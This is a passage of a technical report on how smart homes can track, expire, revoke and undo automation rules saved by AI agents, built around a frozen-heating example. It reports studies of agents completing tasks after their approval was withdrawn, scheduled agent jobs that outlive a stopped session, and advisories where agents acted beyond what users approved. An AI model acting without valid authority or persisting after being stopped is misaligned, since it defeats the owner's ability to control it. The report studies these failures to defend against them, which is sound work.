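The platform will sign a tag even if the agent gives the wrong purpose, so a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. The platform should therefore fill in what it can observe, such as the account, the time and the tap on "Save", and mark the rest as the agent's statement. Somebody could also delete the tag, which would make the rule look like one Maria wrote by hand. To prevent that, the platform could require a tag on every rule, including those people write, and flag any rule without one.

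Even a perfect record of where a rule came from doesn't give the rule permission to act. Ding and colleagues treat provenance as separate from authority, which is whatever allows a stored item to influence an action. If Maria withdraws the agent's access in November, it remains true that she approved the rule in October, but whether the rule may keep switching off her heating is a separate decision. If a platform accepted the provenance tag as permission, anyone who copied the tag would also gain the permission.

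The platform can also use a rule's origin when it decides whether to let the rule act. ProvThings has a policy language that can block an action or notify someone based on the events that led to it. A household could use this to require confirmation whenever a rule made by an agent is about to turn off the heating in freezing weather. This would work only if the tag marking the rule as made by an agent was still there when the rule fired.

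### Labels in current products

Home Assistant has no documented field that marks an automation as made by AI. It is unclear whether Google, Amazon, Samsung or Apple record which automations their assistants create. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 are more general. South's paper concerns how agents identify themselves to other services, and Ding and colleagues cover all kinds of stored information. In the 435 works they classified, they found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on governing it.

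Some newer features help indirectly. According to Releasebot, Home Assistant's December 2026 release shows when each long-lived access token was last used and lets AI assistants organize labels. The last-used date can show that an agent's token is still in use, but not which rules the agent saved with it.

For now, an owner can give the agent its own account and tell it to put the session number, the date and the original request in the description of every rule it saves. When HA-MCP edits an automation, it also automatically backs up the previous version. Maria could then find the agent's rules by searching their descriptions, and remove them if she stopped using the agent. She would have to sort by hand through any rules the agent had already saved under her name.

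## Can changes made by an AI agent expire by themselves?

Maria could search for the rules her agent had saved, but only if she remembered to look. If every rule had an end date, the forgotten ones would stop on their own. File servers, routers and solar inverters already use such end dates, and several 2026 proposals would extend them to AI agents. No known published study has tested end dates on rules that an agent saved in a home.

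### What a lease does

A lease, in computing, is a right that ends at a fixed time unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton proposed the idea for shared files in *Leases* (1989). Computers on a network keep local copies of files so that they don't have to ask the server each time, but a copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. In their design, the server attaches a lease of, say, ten seconds to each copy. Until the lease ends, nobody can change the file without the holder's approval. After that, the holder has to ask for an extension before using its copy again.

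Because a lease expires, the server can't be left waiting forever for approval from a computer that has crashed or lost its connection. If the lease lasts ten seconds, the server waits ten seconds at most.

The holder has to stop slightly before the server considers the lease over, or both could act at once. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable time as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

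Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time a computer takes to send or receive it, and ε allows for differences between clocks. For a lease of several days, the correction is tiny.

Shortening a lease reduces the wait after a crash but requires more renewals. Gray and Cheriton compared lease lengths using a record of file accesses. A ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what it would be if computers checked with the server every time. Total server traffic was only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never ended, so longer leases would have reduced it little. A household could not renew its rules every ten seconds because people would have to answer the requests.

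Leases can also withdraw a right from a computer that nobody can reach. Gray and Cheriton's server can send a single message at regular intervals to extend all the leases on programs that every computer uses. To change one of these programs, the server leaves it out of the next message and waits for the old leases to end.

### Permission, rule and state

In the heating example, an end date could apply to the agent's permission, the stored rule, or the "off" state the rule produces, each with a different effect.

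| What expires | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permission | New tool calls | The saved rule and the thermostat's "off" |
| The rule | Future firings | An "off" that the rule has already sent |
| The "off" state | The current shutdown | The rule, which can fire again after the next departure |

Access that expires is already common. SmartThings access tokens, for example, last 24 hours, but a rule that an agent saves during that time can keep running for years.

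When a rule expires, the changes it has already made to the thermostat aren't necessarily undone. Suppose Maria's rule, which the agent saved on 14 October at 19:05, has a 30-day lease that she renews once, so it ends on Sunday 13 December at 19:05. The family goes away on Friday 11 December, and the rule switches the heating off at 20:00 that evening. When the lease ends 47 hours later, the rule engine disables the rule, but the thermostat stays set to "off" and the house keeps cooling.

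To prevent this, the rule engine could return the thermostat to a default state when a rule expires. The thermostat could also limit how long it stays off, which would work even if the hub broke down.

### Settings that return to a default

Solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use in the grid, often receive commands from a separate controller. If the controller limits an inverter to half power and then fails, the limit could stay in place indefinitely. The *SunSpec DER Information Model Specification* (2024), from the SunSpec Alliance, a trade association for solar and storage companies, addresses this with reversion timers.

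The controller stores three values in the inverter: the new setting, an alternative setting, and a timeout in seconds. For example, it might set a power limit of 50 percent, an alternative of 100 percent, and a timeout of 600 seconds. If the controller updates the setting within 600 seconds, the countdown restarts. If it doesn't, the inverter switches to 100 percent. Another value gives the number of seconds remaining, so monitoring software can determine when a temporary setting will end.

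A controller that keeps updating the setting renews it automatically. But a timeout of zero turns the timer off. The timers for power limits are also optional, so a buyer can't assume that an inverter has them. The inverter maker Fronius covers reversion timers in one of its manuals.

Under IEEE 2030.5, a standard for communication between utilities and equipment such as inverters, a utility can send control events that take effect for a limited time. When no event is active, the equipment uses the values set by a default control, according to the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group's *Common Smart Inverter Profile V2.1* (2018). Australian utilities use these defaults as a failsafe, for example when the connection is lost. The utility chooses the default in advance, so it may differ from what the inverter was doing before the event.

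Many thermostats have a simpler version, the temporary hold. If the weekly program sets 20 °C for the evening and 16 °C from ten o'clock, and an agent changes the target to 23 °C at seven, a temporary hold keeps it there until ten, when the program takes over again. Where a thermostat also offers permanent holds, an agent could use temporary ones unless the user asks for a lasting change. This might not help with the heating rule, because "off" is often a separate mode that the weekly program doesn't end.

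BACnet controllers in larger buildings keep an operator's override until somebody clears it. This is useful when, for example, a technician has switched off a fan to work on it and would not want it to restart after an hour. Building software can add its own time limit, but if the countdown runs on the operator's computer instead of in the controller, the override stays in place if that computer crashes.

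### Changes on trial

One wrong setting can lock an engineer out of a distant router. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), an internet standard for configuring network equipment, includes a feature for such changes called confirmed commit. The device applies the new configuration and starts a countdown, which lasts 600 seconds unless the engineer sets another time. If a confirming command doesn't arrive before the countdown ends, the device restores the earlier configuration.

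The confirmation tests the connection, because an engineer who has lost access can't send it. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how the device restores access by automatically returning to the old configuration if no confirmation arrives by the deadline.

The old configuration also returns if the device reboots before the deadline. The same happens if the session ends, unless the client has marked the change as persistent, in which case any session with the right code can confirm it. This rule would suit AI agents because if an agent changed a home router's settings and then crashed, the change would disappear when the session ended.

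Agents often make several changes in a row, which makes it less obvious what the device should revert to. In the mailing-list thread *Confirmed commit* (2013), a developer described a setting that did not exist until one trial change set it to 20. A second trial change set it to 30, and nobody confirmed either. The developer asked whether the device should go back to 20 or remove the setting. Jonathan Hansford reported a related ambiguity, which the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) lists as held for a future update of the standard. In *Errata Held for Document Update*, Hansford quotes wording that a rebooting device returns to its state before "the sequence of confirmed commits", so in this example the setting would disappear.

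Restoring a whole configuration can also remove other people's changes. Suppose a home hub had this feature, and an agent made a trial change to the heating at 7:00. At 7:05, Maria adds a minimum temperature of 12 °C. Nobody confirms the agent's change, so at 7:10 the hub restores the configuration from before 7:00, which removes Maria's minimum. Enns warns about this problem and recommends that a client lock the configuration during a trial, which would have made Maria wait until 7:10.

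MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes a similar trial for firmware. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader for small devices. In a test swap, it exchanges the old and new firmware images in the device's memory and starts the new one. The new firmware can then run a self-test and mark itself as working. If the mark is missing at the next restart, MCUboot swaps the old version back.

This trial has no time limit and ends only when the firmware writes the mark or the device restarts. If the new version hangs without restarting, the device stays stuck until something resets it. A manufacturer can also make the new version permanent at once, or build the bootloader to overwrite the old image, which leaves no old version to restore.

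The self-test determines which faults a trial can catch. If the LockState locks had kept the old firmware and marked the new version as working only after reaching the company's server, they could have recovered at the next restart.

| Mechanism | What keeps the change | What follows otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SunSpec reversion timer | Another update before the timeout | A preset alternative |
| IEEE 2030.5 event | A further event | The default control |
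| Temporary thermostat hold | A new hold | The weekly program |
| NETCONF confirmed commit | One confirmation, by default within ten minutes | The earlier configuration |
| MCUboot test swap | A mark from the new firmware before the next restart | The earlier firmware |
| BACnet override | Nothing further | It stays until somebody clears it |

A change made through a confirmed commit or test swap becomes permanent after one confirmation, while a lease must be confirmed again each time it runs out. Leases are therefore more useful against the January problem, because the heating rule would have passed any ten-minute test in October.

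### Proposals for AI agents

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that every permission an AI agent holds should expire. The design is for companies whose agents work on business records. Each permission, which Tallam calls a capability, combines a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and a time to live, after which the system removes it. An agent that needs a capability for longer must have it renewed, and the system logs each renewal.

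When one agent passes a capability to another, the new time to live can't exceed the old one:

τ_{i+1} ≤ τ_i

This condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose Maria gives her agent the right to control the heating for 30 days, and on day 29 the agent gives a rule the same right for 30 days. The two periods are equal, so the condition holds, but the rule's right would run until day 59. Before each action, Tallam's system also checks that every grant of the right is still valid, from the original person's to the one held by whatever is acting now. Maria's grant to the agent ends on day 30, so the rule would stop then too. In a home, this would work only if the rule engine made the check every time a rule fired.

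Tallam built the central part of the system and found that it limited delegated rights correctly in every trial and took only a few microseconds per decision. The full system has not yet been tested with working agents.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) covers agents that run at regular intervals when no user is present. In the paper's system, AgentBound, the owner signs a standing delegation that specifies the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs and an end date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. At the start of each run, the system fetches the latest version of the owner's rules, then uses the delegation to issue a short-lived right for that run.

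In Maria's house, the standing delegation might last until 31 March. Each time the heating rule was about to fire, the rule engine would request the right to send "off" within the next few minutes. If Maria had added "never switch the heating off when it is freezing outside" in December, the system would refuse the request in January, and nobody would have to find and edit the October rule. If the hub couldn't reach the system, it would get no right and the heating would stay on.

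This check, like others made only when a rule fires, would miss a frost that arrives on Saturday, after the system has allowed Friday's "off". Kaul and colleagues have defined a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results. They also designed AgentBound for agents, so a home's rule engine would need extra software to use it.

Permissions can also be limited by things other than time. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for a permission that becomes outdated before its token expires, for instance because the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. They suggest also tracking when a person approved the task, when the system last checked the policy and how often the agent has used the permission. A limit on the number of uses would suit some actions, such as letting in one courier, but it would suit the heating rule poorly, because that rule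 can do damage by firing just once in a cold week. In a holiday home where the rule fires twice a month, a limit of 30 uses would take 15 months to reach.

### End dates for the heating rule

With a 30-day lease, the October rule ends on 13 November. It would need three renewals, by 13 November, 13 December and 12 January, to still be in force on Friday 15 January. If Maria ignored the first renewal request, the rule would expire and the heating would stay on while the family was out, which at worst would mean a higher bill.

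A shorter lease increases this protection but requires more requests. The figures in the table are for a home with 70 rules, like the one in Hsu and colleagues' study, with a separate request for each rule.

| Length of lease | First end date | Requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 November | About 850 |
| 90 days | 12 January | About 280 |
| 365 days | 14 October 2027 | 70 |

The 90-day lease lasts into January even without a renewal. The 30-day lease does well here partly because the agent saved the rule in mid-October. If the agent had saved it on 20 December, the 30-day lease would have lasted until 19 January and covered some of the coldest weeks. An end date based on the season, such as "until the first forecast of frost", would be more reliable.

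A limit on how long the heating can stay off protects the house no matter when the rule was saved. Under the earlier cooling formula, a house with a time constant of 40 hours falls to 6.5 °C after 24 hours and −5 °C after 72 when it is −10 °C outside. A 24-hour limit would protect the pipes here, but a 72-hour limit would come too late.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest time the heating can stay off before the house falls from 20 °C to 5 °C:

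t = τ ln((20 − T_out) / (5 − T_out))

| Outdoor temperature | Hours if τ = 20 | if τ = 40 | if τ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 18 | 37 | 73 |
| −10 °C | 14 | 28 | 55 |
| −20 °C | 9 | 19 | 38 |

A fixed limit of 24 hours is too long for the poorly insulated house in all three rows, and for the average one at −20 °C. A household that doesn't know its time constant could choose a shorter limit, such as eight hours, though the rule would then save less energy. A minimum temperature is still the better safeguard because it responds to how cold the house is. The time limit is a useful backup because it needs no temperature reading.

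The savings can continue after the "off" state ends. If the thermostat then holds the house at 12 °C, the difference from the outdoor temperature is 22 degrees, instead of 30 at 20 °C, so the house needs about 73 percent as much heat.

If a household's platform accepts dates as conditions, the agent can already give a rule an end date by writing it as "when nobody has been home for two hours, and it is before 13 November, switch the heating off". The rule stays on the hub after that date but does nothing. A second automation that disables the first, like the one that ended the pause in the evening music, is less reliable.

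### Rules that should not expire

Suppose the agent saves the heating rule together with a working frost rule, and both have 30-day leases. In November Maria is asked to renew each one. She recognizes "Away heating" and renews it. The frost rule has never fired, so she assumes she doesn't need it and lets it lapse. The house is now in more danger than if neither rule had an end date.

A platform could prevent this by putting related rules under one lease, so that Maria must keep both or neither. It could also let protective rules run without an end date, but someone would have to decide which rules are protective. For example, TAPFixer's repair for the unattended heater protects against fire but not frost.

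The order in which paired rules expire also matters. If the rule that turns the heating on when someone arrives expires while the house is empty and the heating is off, the heating stays off when the family comes home.

### Renewals that nobody thinks about

If the agent can renew its own rules, a renewed lease shows only that the agent is still running. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer can request extensions before its leases expire, so an idle computer keeps renewing leases on files it isn't using. An agent with a weekly maintenance task could likewise renew the heating rule all winter without considering the weather.

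Repeated commands can also keep a reversion timer from expiring. Under the SunSpec Alliance's rules, updating a setting restarts the countdown. If a thermostat worked the same way and the hub repeated its "off" command every hour, a 24-hour limit would never end the shutdown. To prevent this, the thermostat would have to count from the first "off" command, regardless of repeats.

Gray and Cheriton designed leases to cope with crashes and lost messages. Their design does not cover most Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but behaves wrongly. An agent that keeps renewing a harmful rule fails in this way, so a lease needs a separate check of whether the rule should continue.

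Asking a person provides such a check only if the person reads the question. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to fatigue and blanket approvals. Gray and Cheriton recommend that a computer extend all its leases together to save network messages. In a home, this would mean a "renew all" button for 70 rules, which most people would probably press without checking each rule.

A more useful request would give Maria new information. In November it might read: "This rule has switched the heating off 22 times since 14 October. It has no minimum temperature, and frost is likely before the next renewal. Do you want to keep it?" The platform could also limit these requests to rules that control heating, locks or water, and let a rule that dims a lamp run for years.

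### Clocks, restarts and slow faults

A change expires on time only if the clock that times it is accurate. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a fast server clock or a slow holder's clock can cause errors, because the holder may keep using a lease that has already expired on the server. The opposite faults only cause extra messages. Ordinary drift is harmless over 24 hours, since a clock that is one percent slow ends the shutdown about 14 minutes late.

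A reset is more serious. Some small devices lose the date in a power cut and start again at a fixed date, such as 1 January 2000. A rule that expires on 13 November 2026 would then appear to have almost 27 years left. A device can avoid this by counting down the remaining time instead of comparing dates, but it has to keep the count through a restart. If a thermostat stores "off" in permanent memory and the countdown in working memory, a brief power cut erases the countdown and leaves the heating off. NETCONF avoids the problem by treating a reboot as the end of the trial. Long leases can also exceed what a device can count. For example, 60 days in milliseconds is too large for the 32-bit counter described earlier.

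A trial can end before a fault appears. The Nest battery fault took about two weeks to appear, so a self-test in the first few minutes would have passed. With a bootloader like MCUboot, a manufacturer could have the firmware wait three weeks before marking itself as working. A thermostat whose battery ran down in the second week would then return to the old version when it restarted. But any power cut during those three weeks would also undo a good update, along with its security fixes. The old version also might not be able to read settings that the new one had converted.

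### A safe place to return to

The state that follows an expired change can be worse than the change itself. For example, a solar inverter may return to full output when its power limit expires. If the utility set the limit because the local lines were overloaded, they will be overloaded again. Having the inverter fall back to zero output would protect the lines, but it would waste solar power whenever the controller lost its connection. The SunSpec Alliance leaves that choice to whoever configures the inverter.

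Returning to the previous state is convenient because nobody has to choose a default, but it assumes that the previous state is still suitable. In October, Maria's thermostat was heating to 20 °C, so returning to that setting in January would protect the pipes. If she had made the same request in July, when the heating was already off for the summer, the temporary change would have ended in January by restoring "off".

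For a thermostat, a fixed default such as "heat to 12 °C" avoids this. The agent should not be able to change this default with the permission it uses for ordinary commands, because one mistaken tool call could then make the default unsafe as well. The default also has to suit whoever is in the house, since 12 °C protects the pipes but would still leave the visiting grandmother cold.

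## Does stopping an agent stop what it has set up?

A lease ends a change on a date set in advance, but sometimes a person wants to end it immediately. Suppose the heating rule has no lease, and the family goes away on Friday 15 January. At noon on Saturday, Maria checks her phone and finds the hallway at 10 °C. She opens the agent's app and presses "Stop". The agent stops, but the house keeps cooling because the rule engine sent "off" 16 hours earlier, and the thermostat will keep that setting whether or not the agent is running.

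Most of the research below concerns AI agents, but the tests involve programming, business records and simulated effects. None involved stopping an agent after it had saved an automation rule in a home.

### Five things that "stop" can mean

Maria could stop five different things, and each has a different effect on the heating rule.

| What Maria does | The agent | The rule | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
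| Ends the process, so the agent's program shuts down | Stops until somebody restarts it | Keeps firing | Stays off |
| Cancels the task the agent is working on | Gives up the task, perhaps after finishing the current step | Keeps firing | Stays off |
| Revokes the credential, so the hub rejects the agent's token | Keeps running but can't use the hub | Keeps firing, unless the platform rechecks the agent's access each time | Stays off |
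| Deletes the rule | Can save it again | Gone | Stays off |
| Returns the thermostat to its default state, such as "heat to 12 °C" | No change | Fires again after the next departure | Heats the house |

To warm the house, Maria has to turn the heating back on. She also has to delete or disable the rule, because nothing else reliably prevents the next shutdown. She should revoke the agent's credential too, or an agent with a weekly maintenance task might save the rule again.

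### Schedules that outlast a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can schedule prompts for itself. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Esc or Ctrl+C does not stop a loop that runs at a fixed interval, such as every five minutes. The loop runs until the user asks Claude to cancel it or it expires after seven days. Esc does stop a "self-paced" loop, but Anthropic notes that detaching from a background session with Ctrl+C leaves it running.

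Closing a Claude Code session may pause its scheduled tasks rather than cancel them. When the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores recurring tasks that have not expired and one-time tasks that are not yet due. Users can also schedule tasks in Anthropic's cloud, where the tasks run even when the user's computer is off.

Claude Code has a setting that turns off its scheduler, which also stops already scheduled tasks from firing. This works because the setting acts on the software that runs the schedules. A similar switch on a home's rule engine would stop the heating rule, but also every other rule in the house.

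*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes scheduled jobs in OpenClaw that can run in their own sessions, so closing the main conversation may not end them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that scheduled tasks persist when a user suspends and resumes a session, but the session's permission mode does not. A task could therefore return under different permissions from those the user had chosen.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes fixed cleanup rules for ending an agent, such as cancelling unfinished tool calls, revoking tokens, closing sessions and writing a final record. None of these steps would remove the heating rule, because the tool call that saved it finished in October.

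### What continued after a stop

Even unfinished tool calls can be hard to stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Small test programs paused, cancelled or timed out a run and recorded whether an action still took effect. The programs used no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | Action finished after cancellation | Action finished after a timeout |
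|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before actions | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action had finished |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks involved tools running on a separate thread that the main program could not interrupt. Three of the frameworks cancelled cleanly when the tools were written to accept interruptions. A user who presses "Cancel" can't tell which type of tool is running.

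The approval failure occurs when an agent requests two actions in the same step. Suppose it asks Maria to approve a heating rule and at the same time puts a permanent hold on the thermostat. The framework pauses only the branch waiting for her answer, so the hold takes effect while she is still reading. If she rejects the rule, the hold remains.

To measure how often this happens with real models, Khan ran three tasks, chosen because they provoked the failure, 100 times each with four models in LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. On ordinary customer service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. But when a task called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both at once in all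 500 runs. Household requests such as "turn off the heating and lock the door" also call for two separate actions.

A third fault could leave a household with duplicate rules. When a paused run resumed, both versions of LangGraph repeated work they had done before the pause. If that work included saving the heating rule, the hub might store two copies, and Maria might delete only one.

Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before the action takes effect. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It would still miss the rule engine's later commands, as would the other monitors that check an agent's tool calls.

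Khan ranks late cancellation as less serious than a failed approval because it lets at most one unfinished action complete. But in a home, that action could be saving a rule that keeps running all winter.

### Withdrawing authority from everything at once

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address work that continues after an agent has stopped. Their September 2026 design treats a cancellation as a request that may or may not succeed. For a home, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

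1. Maria withdraws the agent's authority. From then on, nobody can use it to create new tasks, credentials or rules.
2. The system lists everything that could still act on the old authority, including timers, rules, queued jobs and credentials that the agent has passed on.
3. Every place where an effect can take hold, such as the rule engine, starts refusing actions that depend on the old authority. Zhu and Wang call this block a fence.
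4. The system accounts for messages already on their way. Each must have arrived somewhere on the list, met a refusal or expired.
5. The system reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The fourth step is necessary because two systems can both report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. If, for example, a manufacturer's cloud does not list its timers, the answer is "cannot tell", and waiting longer does not change it to "stopped".

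The fence follows a simple rule. If an action k depends on the old authority, and b is the moment when the fence takes effect at that place, then the place may accept k only if

k comes before b

Suppose Maria withdraws the authority at 19:58, the heating rule fires at 20:00, and the hub's fence takes effect at 20:01. The hub sends "off" and records that it sent the command before the fence took effect. Once everything else is accounted for, the system can correctly report "stopped", even though the thermostat is off and the house is cooling. "Stopped" means that the old authority can cause no new effects. Zhu and Wang exclude physical consequences and the reversal of earlier effects from that meaning, so somebody still has to return the thermostat to a safe state.

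The design was tested with 17 small cases on simulated systems. In the most relevant cases, a separate process had already scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the test did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Withdrew the authority without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Withdrew the authority and added a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
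| Did the same, then restarted the system or used a process with outdated information | 2 | Refused in both |

In the cancellation cases, the process confirmed the cancellation before the effect arrived, but the effect still took hold. All 17 cases turned out as the researchers had specified. The effects were only entries in a file, and the test contacted no outside service, so it shows that the fence stopped the late effect in this program, but not how reliably home platforms could build one.

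### When a revocation doesn't reach every device

A fence works only where it has been installed, and a confirmation can arrive too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver confirms that the message arrived.
4. The receiver stores it.
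5. Every gateway, meaning the software in front of the tools, starts refusing the agent.
6. No further effects occur during a set period.

The researchers set up eight gateways and two receivers, with each receiver responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored the revocation, but the revocation did not reach its gateways, and 112 of 225 later calls took effect. This share reflects how the researchers had divided the calls between the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails. When they restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

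The same gap could occur in a home with two platforms. Maria's hub might confirm that it has cut off the agent while the thermostat maker's cloud still accepts the agent's commands. Earlier research found related problems in smart homes without AI agents. Dark Reading reported on a study of ten device clouds, including Google Home, SmartThings and Philips Hue, that found five serious flaws in how they share access. Such flaws could let a holiday guest keep access to a home after the host thought it had ended.

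South calls revocation "largely unsolved" when agents delegate authority to other agents, because there is no clear way to pass the revocation down the chain of delegation.

### Checking the approval each time a rule fires

Revocation begins when somebody decides to stop an agent. Commit-time authorization, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first proposed in July, instead checks the approval at the moment an effect is about to occur. The effect c may go ahead only if

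there is a justification J for c with grant ∧ premises ∧ dependencies ∧ binding ∧ eligibility

where ∧ means "and". The table applies these five kinds of evidence to the heating rule on 15 January.

| Evidence | What has to be true at 20:00 |
|---|---|
| Grant | Maria's approval still stands and covers switching off this thermostat |
| Premises | The facts behind her approval still hold, such as an outdoor temperature above freezing |
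| Dependencies | Anything that had to happen first has happened, such as the arrival of the latest presence reports |
| Binding | The command about to go out is the one her approval covers |
| Eligibility | Nobody has paused or replaced the rule |

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose Maria approves version 1 of the rule in October and version 2 in November, then withdraws her approval of version 2. A careless check might correctly find that version 1 has a valid approval and that version 2 is the current text, then let version 2 run even though no remaining approval covers it.

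Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, after a user permanently allowed one exact command, OpenClaw would also accept the same program with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In one of these, which resembles the heating rule, OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though its owner had tightened the policy in the meantime. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are across products.

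A further experiment tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 business tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it was based on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without valid authority.

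| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused some requests under its cybersecurity rules. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent could not have discovered the change. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible to an agent that looked again, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those tasks without authority. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool in nearly every run. When the service itself checked the approval at the moment of the change, it refused every unauthorized one.

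An ordinary rule engine is always in the "no signal" position because it checks only the conditions written into the rule. A notice that winter has arrived would not change what it does.

### What a rule engine would need

A standing approval can count as a grant under Santos-Grueiro's design if the approval service can derive from it a specific permission for each effect. To apply the design to the heating rule, a rule engine would need:

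- a record of what Maria approved, including the exact rule, the thermostat and the command
- a list of the facts on which her approval depended
- trustworthy, current sources for those facts, such as a weather service
- a way to make the check and send the command as one step, so that nothing can change in between
- control over every route by which the rule's command could reach the thermostat

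Listing the facts is the hardest part. The design can't protect against a danger that nobody listed, such as frost, just as a model checker can't check a property it wasn't given.

If Maria's approval is stored in the cloud and the rule is stored on the hub, the hub can't check both in one step. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived permission that works once, for one exact command. If Maria withdraws her approval after the service issues the permission, the hub can still use it until it expires. In tests with a ticket service, the new checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle.

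The hub refuses a command when it can't confirm the approval. This is fairly safe for the heating rule, but it could be disastrous for a frost rule, because the heating would stay off if the internet failed on a cold night. The hub would need to exempt protective commands or store their approvals locally.

### The cost of deleting everything

If Maria responds to a frozen weekend by deleting every rule the agent ever made, she may remove some that other people now rely on. For example, the agent might have saved a rule at Maria's request that warms her mother's bedroom at six every morning. A provenance tag would show that Maria asked for the rule, but not that her mother now relies on it.

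Zhu and Wang's design lets shared work continue if someone else's authority is sufficient by itself. If the grandmother may also control the bedroom heating, the system can transfer the rule to her authority, provided the rule does exactly what it did before. The transfer must be explicit, because otherwise the agent's old authority could remain in effect under her name. If the rule required both women's approval, Maria's withdrawal would end it. The researchers tested one case of each kind, and both worked as intended.

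Removing rules suddenly can also be dangerous. Deleting a frost rule is as risky as letting it expire, and paired rules can be deleted when only the first has run. Suppose one rule opens a garden valve at 6:00 and another closes it at 6:20. Deleting both at 6:10 leaves the water running.

South recommends that when a company permanently removes an agent's identity, it either transfer the agent's remaining resources to a new owner or shut them down. A household could do the same with each rule the agent created.

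Maria should first set the thermostat to heat, because the house is getting colder while she looks for the cause. Next she should revoke the agent's credential and end its process, so that it can't save new rules while she works. She can then disable the heating rule and go through the others one by one, leaving frost protection and any half-finished pairs in place until she has replaced them. At this stage she should disable rules rather than delete them, so that she can turn one back on if somebody complains about a cold bedroom.

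## What can be undone after a rule or update has acted?

Maria can disable the heating rule in seconds, but that doesn't undo the 16 hours the house has already gone without heat. If she had noticed on Monday instead of Saturday, a pipe might also have burst.

In the 1980s, database researchers developed ways to compensate for completed steps, and SafeHome later applied similar ideas to ordinary home routines. The 2026 studies below concern AI agents, but their experiments involved files, databases, web browsers and simulated tools. None tested reversing the effects of a rule that an agent had saved in a home.

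### The rule, the temperature and the pipe

The heating rule can leave three things to put right, and each needs something different.

| What changed | How to undo it | What that takes | How long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored rule | Delete it or restore an earlier version | A saved copy, if the agent edited an existing rule | Seconds | Anything the rule has already done |
| The temperature | Heat the house | Time and energy | Hours | The hours that people or pets spent in the cold |
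| A burst pipe | Repair it | A plumber and money | Days or weeks | Whatever the water ruined |

Deleting the rule is enough if the agent created it. If the agent removed the temperature limit from a rule Maria already had, she needs a copy of the old text to restore the rule.

The time it takes to warm the house follows from the same simple model as the cooling formula:

t = τ ln((T_max − T_now) / (T_max − T_target))

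T_max is the temperature the house would eventually reach if the boiler ran continuously at full power. If the boiler can keep the house 50 degrees warmer than the air outside, T_max is 40 °C when it is −10 °C outdoors. With a time constant of 40 hours, warming the house from 10 to 20 °C takes 40 × ln(30/20), or about 16 hours, which is as long as the heating was off. The air would probably feel warm sooner, because the model treats air, walls and furniture as a single mass. The boiler uses less fuel to reheat the house than it saved while it was off.

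Heating the house again does not repair a cracked pipe, and it can start a flood, because a pipe that cracked when it froze often leaks only when the ice inside it melts. If the pipes may have frozen, Maria should shut off the water before she turns the heating back on.

### Making up for a step that cannot be reversed

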